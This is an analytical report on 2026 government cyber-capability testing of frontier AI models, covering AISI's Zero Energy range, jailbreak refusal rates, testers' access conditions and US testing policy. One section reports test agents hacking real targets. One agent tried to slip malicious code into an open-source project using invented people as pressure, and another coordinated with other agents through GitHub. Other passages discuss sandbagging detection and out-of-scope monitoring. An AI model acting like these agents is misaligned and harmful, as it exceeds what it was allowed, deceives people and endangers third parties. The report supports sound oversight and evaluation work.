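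AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what ordinary customers could do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to get forbidden cyber assistance, while Sol refused 59%. Attacking a network also takes many exchanges, and any of them might trigger a refusal or draw OpenAI's attention. OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and requires separate verification for its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a story in The Guardian.

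On the other hand, the results may understate the models' ability because elicitation was limited. AISI noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. The success rate on Zero Energy is already near its maximum, so better elicitation would mostly make runs cheaper and faster, but it could make more difference on a harder network. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a skilled person working with a model might well do better than the model alone.

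AISI concluded that its findings should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' ability, since they did at least this much under these conditions and AISI thinks their unfamiliar behaviour is a sign that they can do more. But the findings do not establish a minimum level of danger to real organisations. A company without the routing error, with the Windows protections switched on and with a security team on duty would be harder to attack than Zero Energy, and the models might fail there. According to Curs de Guvernare, AISI called the result evidence of substantial progress but said that it needed to be interpreted with nuance.

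### How long AISI expected the range to last

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the prediction was wrong by at least about four months.

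Part of the problem is that ranges take a long time to build. Zero Energy took five months, slightly longer than AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for narrow cyber tasks. If that rate applied to ranges, a network designed to be slightly too hard for current models would be well within the ability of new models by the time it was ready. Designers would have to build for models about twice as capable as the ones they had when they started, without being able to test whether they had set the difficulty correctly.

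AISI accurately states that it sees no evidence of a slowdown, but Zero Energy couldn't have provided much evidence of one. No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April. A model released five months later finished a much harder range, but the two ranges have no common scale. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so the success rate can't show how much the newer one improved. The fall in cost does show improvement, but a single interval between two models can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

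AISI's forecasts are a better reason to expect fast progress, because they stayed too low in 2026 even after AISI repeatedly raised them. After repeated errors in the same direction, it would be unwise to assume that the next forecast will be too high. These errors justify planning for rapid progress, but they don't measure acceleration.

### Support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in mid-November. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet the threshold by carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. In September there was little public evidence of such an attack.

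Zero Energy supplies much of the evidence that was missing. The models were given only a goal, with no planted route to it, and AISI judged that they had done original research. The evidence is weaker for the other parts of the definition. The network was hardened, but some of its protections were off. The attack also wasn't quite "from start to finish", because the models began inside the outer defences and stopped once they had the administrator's hash. The rating is better supported than it was in September, but a strict reader of the definition could reasonably ask for a run that starts outside the network.

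AISI's result is compatible with Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets. Most tasks in Irregular's hardest suite require a model to break into a single product, such as a phone or a database. A network of strong products can still be weak because of how somebody connected them, as the routing error shows. The models may also have had more time on Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra's median run took almost two days.

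### The NCSC's reading, and what it expects in 2027

On the day of AISI's announcement, Haigh published the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks without help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. But he wrote that the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and that they provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

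That judgement depends on the NCSC's knowledge of real networks as much as on Zero Energy. If many companies are less secure than the range, a model that solves the range should be able to compromise some of them if it has access and nobody stops it. This inference is reasonable and modest, and it is better supported than Haigh's broader comment that "the world of cyber has fundamentally changed compared to a year ago", quoted in Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

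Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to take systems off the internet that don't need to be there, fix flaws in exposed systems within hours, monitor continuously, and replace or disconnect old systems they can't patch. He acknowledged that none of this is new. Much of it addresses parts of an attack that Zero Energy left out. Reducing exposure makes it harder to get in, which the models didn't have to do, and monitoring gives a company the defenders that the range lacked.

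He expects open-weight models to match Astra's abilities during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. That lag would end between January and March 2027 if counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, or between March and May if counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

The early dates are probably too early. AISI measured short lags on narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones, which is more like Zero Energy, the best open-weight models trailed by about seven months. A seven-month lag would put an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra in April 2027 and one of GPT-6.2 Astra in June. These could take longer if open models fail to match the latest jump, or if Chinese developers keep removing hacking functions before release. Haigh's expectation of "during 2027" is plausible because it allows for most of these delays, but it is a projection from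 past lags, and no open-weight model has yet been shown to solve Zero Energy.

If he is right, the safeguards that now keep most people from using AI to do what the Astra models did on Zero Energy will matter much less, because nobody can enforce them on an open-weight model.

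## What access testers were given, and what they could not test

AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off because OpenAI allowed it. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but for closed models both governments need the developer's consent. The developer decides which version the testers see, how long they have it and which safeguards are off, and those choices limit what they can find.

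### Voluntary agreements

AISI gets unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. AISI's blog describes collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, a wider one with Google DeepMind that December, and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI can't test everything, so in its first year it concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best available. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests that the computing power used in training is one way to predict which models those will be.

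The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share findings and access, and exchange staff. They then published joint tests of two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that o1 had reliability problems and trouble with tools, so some of o1's results may reflect how well an unfinished model worked with the testers' software. By the time of the article, the British institute had tested 22 models without naming them but had published only two detailed evaluations, so most of its work was not public.

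The American centre, CAISI, had been testing on a similar scale. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. It also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's orders and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. Officials from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

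CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, but the public has seen only a few. Its published assessments of DeepSeek and Moonshot models used American models mainly for comparison, so the government probably knows far more about American models than it has published.

Access to a model doesn't guarantee an independent test. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier government examinations had involved "a lot of hand holding", with companies explaining what they expected a model to do (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*). Testers who rely on such explanations are less likely to find something the company has missed. CAISI was also working on developers' reluctance to reveal secrets. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March CAISI partnered with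 the non-profit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

### The conditions of each test

The table gives the conditions of the main cyber evaluations of 2026. A dash marks a detail that is not established here, though it may appear in a technical report or system card.

| Evaluation | Version tested | Time with the model | Safeguards | Internet | Model's reasoning | Who approved publication |
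|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Claude Mythos Preview, April and May | Two checkpoints | — | Filters probably off | Probably on | — | — |
| AISI, GPT-5.5, April | Launch checkpoint and one with fewer refusals | — | Reduced in one version | Probably on | — | — |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, May and July | Open-weight releases | No limit set by the developer | The model's own refusals | — | Visible to anyone who runs the model | Developer's consent not needed |
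| AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, July | Hosted by Moonshot, before it published the parameters | About a week | — | — | — | — |
| AISI, runs that led to the July incident | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and five others | — | Filters off | On | Staff read transcripts | — |
| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra, September | — | — | — | Off | At least partly visible | — |
| AISI, Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | — | Off for both Astra models | Off | — | — |

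The entries marked "probably" are based on AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes open internet access and disabled cyber classifiers as standard in its cyber testing. These classifiers are developers' filters, which AISI can turn off because it is a trusted partner.

How long testers had access is unknown for almost every closed model, and this matters a lot because elicitation is slow. The scaffold work that raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points took AISI staff two weeks, about twice as long as the whole Kimi K3 assessment.

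Reading a model's reasoning, the text it writes out before it acts, helps testers tell whether it failed or deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Reading a model's output doesn't settle every question, though. AISI reviewed the July runs with software and human experts and still couldn't say when the agents had understood that they were acting on the real internet.

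The last column has the least information. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is unclear whether AISI or Irregular needed similar approval for their results. A developer with a veto could block embarrassing findings, so it is somewhat reassuring that AISI reported its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

### Agents that left the test

AISI's cyber testing went wrong in July 2026. Staff were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. They had left internet access on so that agents could download tools. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

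In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents had not broken out of their sandbox. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

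Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. If no run mixed models, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%). Those rates aren't reliable estimates of how often the models usually misbehave, because the runs had two faults, which also affect how well they measure hacking ability.

The agents' attempts were not independent. One agent left messages on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found its accounts and files and used them. The confidence intervals for The Last Ones assume that each attempt starts afresh. If an attempt can build on an earlier one, ten attempts provide less evidence than ten independent ones would. There is no evidence that this happened in the spring, but AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

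The second fault was a misconfigured prompt, which in a number of runs led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Failure in such a run is weak evidence about hacking skill. The prompt may also have made misconduct more likely, since AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But it can't fully explain the misconduct, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

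*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside systems during tests. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes AISI's incident as similar to those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some of the incidents happened in Irregular's tests. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reports a statement from OpenAI that Irregular had added safeguards to its testing environment and had communicated about related incidents at other labs using the same environment. A shared environment makes results from different developers easier to compare, but one fault in it can affect all of them.

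### Models without published scores

AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Anthropic separately halted outside cyber tests over the summer.

Between the incident and the end of October, AISI announced no new cyber capability score for any closed model on its blog. On 28 September it reported how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through software the target relies on) in simulations. This tested conduct more than skill, but it shows that AISI was working with one of the newest models again by then. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

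The gap in AISI's published results is largest for Anthropic, whose Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 still have no announced score. AISI ran Mythos 5 on its ranges 43 times in July, so it has some evidence of that model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had no published AISI range results until the Zero Energy announcement on 1 December.

That was about three months after Astra's release. AISI had published its Mythos Preview results in April, the same month Anthropic announced the model. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows by more than half in three months, so a result published this late may describe a model already well behind the best.

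The lack of scores also makes it harder to judge whether the April jump was a one-off. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were the obvious models to add to AISI's chart, but the next published range results came from one developer and used a new network.

### Results before and after the summer

AISI's spring results on The Last Ones probably came from tests with open internet access, while Zero Energy ran with the internet off. A model that can't download a tool has to do without it or build its own, as the Astra models did, so removing internet access probably lowers scores on a range, all else equal. If so, the Astra results are slightly more impressive than the spring ones.

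How much the lack of internet access affects scores is unknown, because AISI has published no test of the same model on the same range with and without the internet. The effect could vary between models, since a model that is good at finding software online loses more than one that writes its own. Internet access can also inflate a score if it lets a model look up an answer or reuse another agent's work, so removing access eliminates some false successes along with real ones.

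AISI's monitoring has also changed. In August it said it was introducing software that could flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. Its previous monitoring had detected the July activity three days after it began. Muncaster quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as warning that detection after the fact isn't enough. The new software would lower an agent's score if it wrongly blocked an unusual attack on the range itself, but stopping the agent from attacking GitHub would not affect a fair score.

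The narrow tasks behind AISI's doubling time are less affected. AISI said it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so new scores on those tasks should be fairly comparable with old ones, unless the controls are newer than the oldest results. But the best models had solved nearly all of the tasks by May.

Irregular's scores are harder to judge. It didn't say when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so the runs may have come before or after the new safeguards. The same question applies to Astra's lead over Mythos 5, which Irregular had tested on its scenarios by June. Astra's lead over both models is large enough that a change in conditions probably wouldn't reverse it.

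### The June order and CAISI's reports

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, moved model testing towards classified agencies. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role through the commerce secretary, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

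Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The draft that Trump postponed in May allowed 90 days before public release, according to CyberScoop. The shorter period leaves testers less time to elicit a model's abilities, although the period could begin well before public release.

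Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The order itself does not stop CAISI from publishing. CAISI kept testing internally. The sources said the White House also had CAISI take down its May announcement of three new agreements. An editor's note in Cybersecurity Dive confirms that the press release disappeared.

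The halt was either brief or partial, because CAISI published findings on three Chinese open-weight models between July and September. Yet in August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports, according to the Associated Press. Officials probably allowed reports on foreign rivals while keeping results for American models internal. But CAISI had already been publishing mostly about Chinese models, so it's hard to say how much the order changed what it published.

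Work outside cyber also continued. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the renamed centre, and published results for about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The new testing process is much harder to examine. A White House official told CBS News that the voluntary framework was finished but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration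 in September, but the administration then declined to produce key ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Secrecy makes the government's "covered frontier model" label less useful as a measurement. Outsiders can dispute OpenAI's Critical rating because OpenAI has published its definition, but nobody outside the government's process can say what a covered model is able to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because these centres don't depend on money from developers.

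### Why the limits exist

AISI tested without filters and with the internet on to make its tests realistic, since a capable attacker has internet access and may get past a developer's protections. AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access on its ranges each time.

Unreleased models are valuable, and any outsider with access to one could leak a developer's secrets. The White House order provides for nondisclosure requirements and protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk. Anthropic had another reason to be careful with outside cyber tests, because its models had broken into three companies during testing.

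The American government's reasons are partly about security and partly about industry. Trump said he postponed the draft order because he disliked parts of it and worried that it would hurt American companies competing with China. White House advisers such as the investor David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow releases, no matter who ran it. But not every developer wanted less testing, and OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, according to the Hindustan Times. A company may prefer a civilian tester it knows to a security agency that could decide a model is too risky.

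These are good reasons to keep tasks, unpatched flaws and unreleased models secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold the conditions of a test. Publishing how many days a tester had, whether it saw the model's reasoning and who approved the text would barely help an attacker or a competitor. Taylor, who set up the American centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants safety benchmarks to be public. That would be risky for hacking tests, because models could be trained on them. Publishing the conditions would help readers compare results without that risk.

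### The claims that suffer most

Limited access most weakens claims about which developer's models are best at hacking in late 2026. OpenAI's lead on the published tests could be real, or it could partly reflect which models AISI had access to and chose to report. Google's and xAI's models are even harder to compare, because the two companies have agreed to American testing whose results may never be made public.

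Claims about what models can't do are also weak, because short access, a plain scaffold or a misconfigured prompt can each make a capable model fail. A success is much stronger evidence. If a model recovers the administrator's password hash on a network with no internet connection, it can do so, however few days AISI had with it. The main exceptions are successes that come from cheating or from mistakes in the network itself, such as the router error on Zero Energy.

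The evidence only partly supports claims that progress sped up over the summer. Astra's success on a hard new range is good evidence of improvement, but AISI's results can't be used to calculate a rate because the range and internet access changed and Anthropic models are missing.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier are too low if the first closed model to reach the same level was not tested. Suppose an open-weight model solves the Zero Energy range in April 2027. It would be seven months behind GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. But if Mythos 5 could already have solved the range when Anthropic released it in June 2026, the true lag would be ten months.
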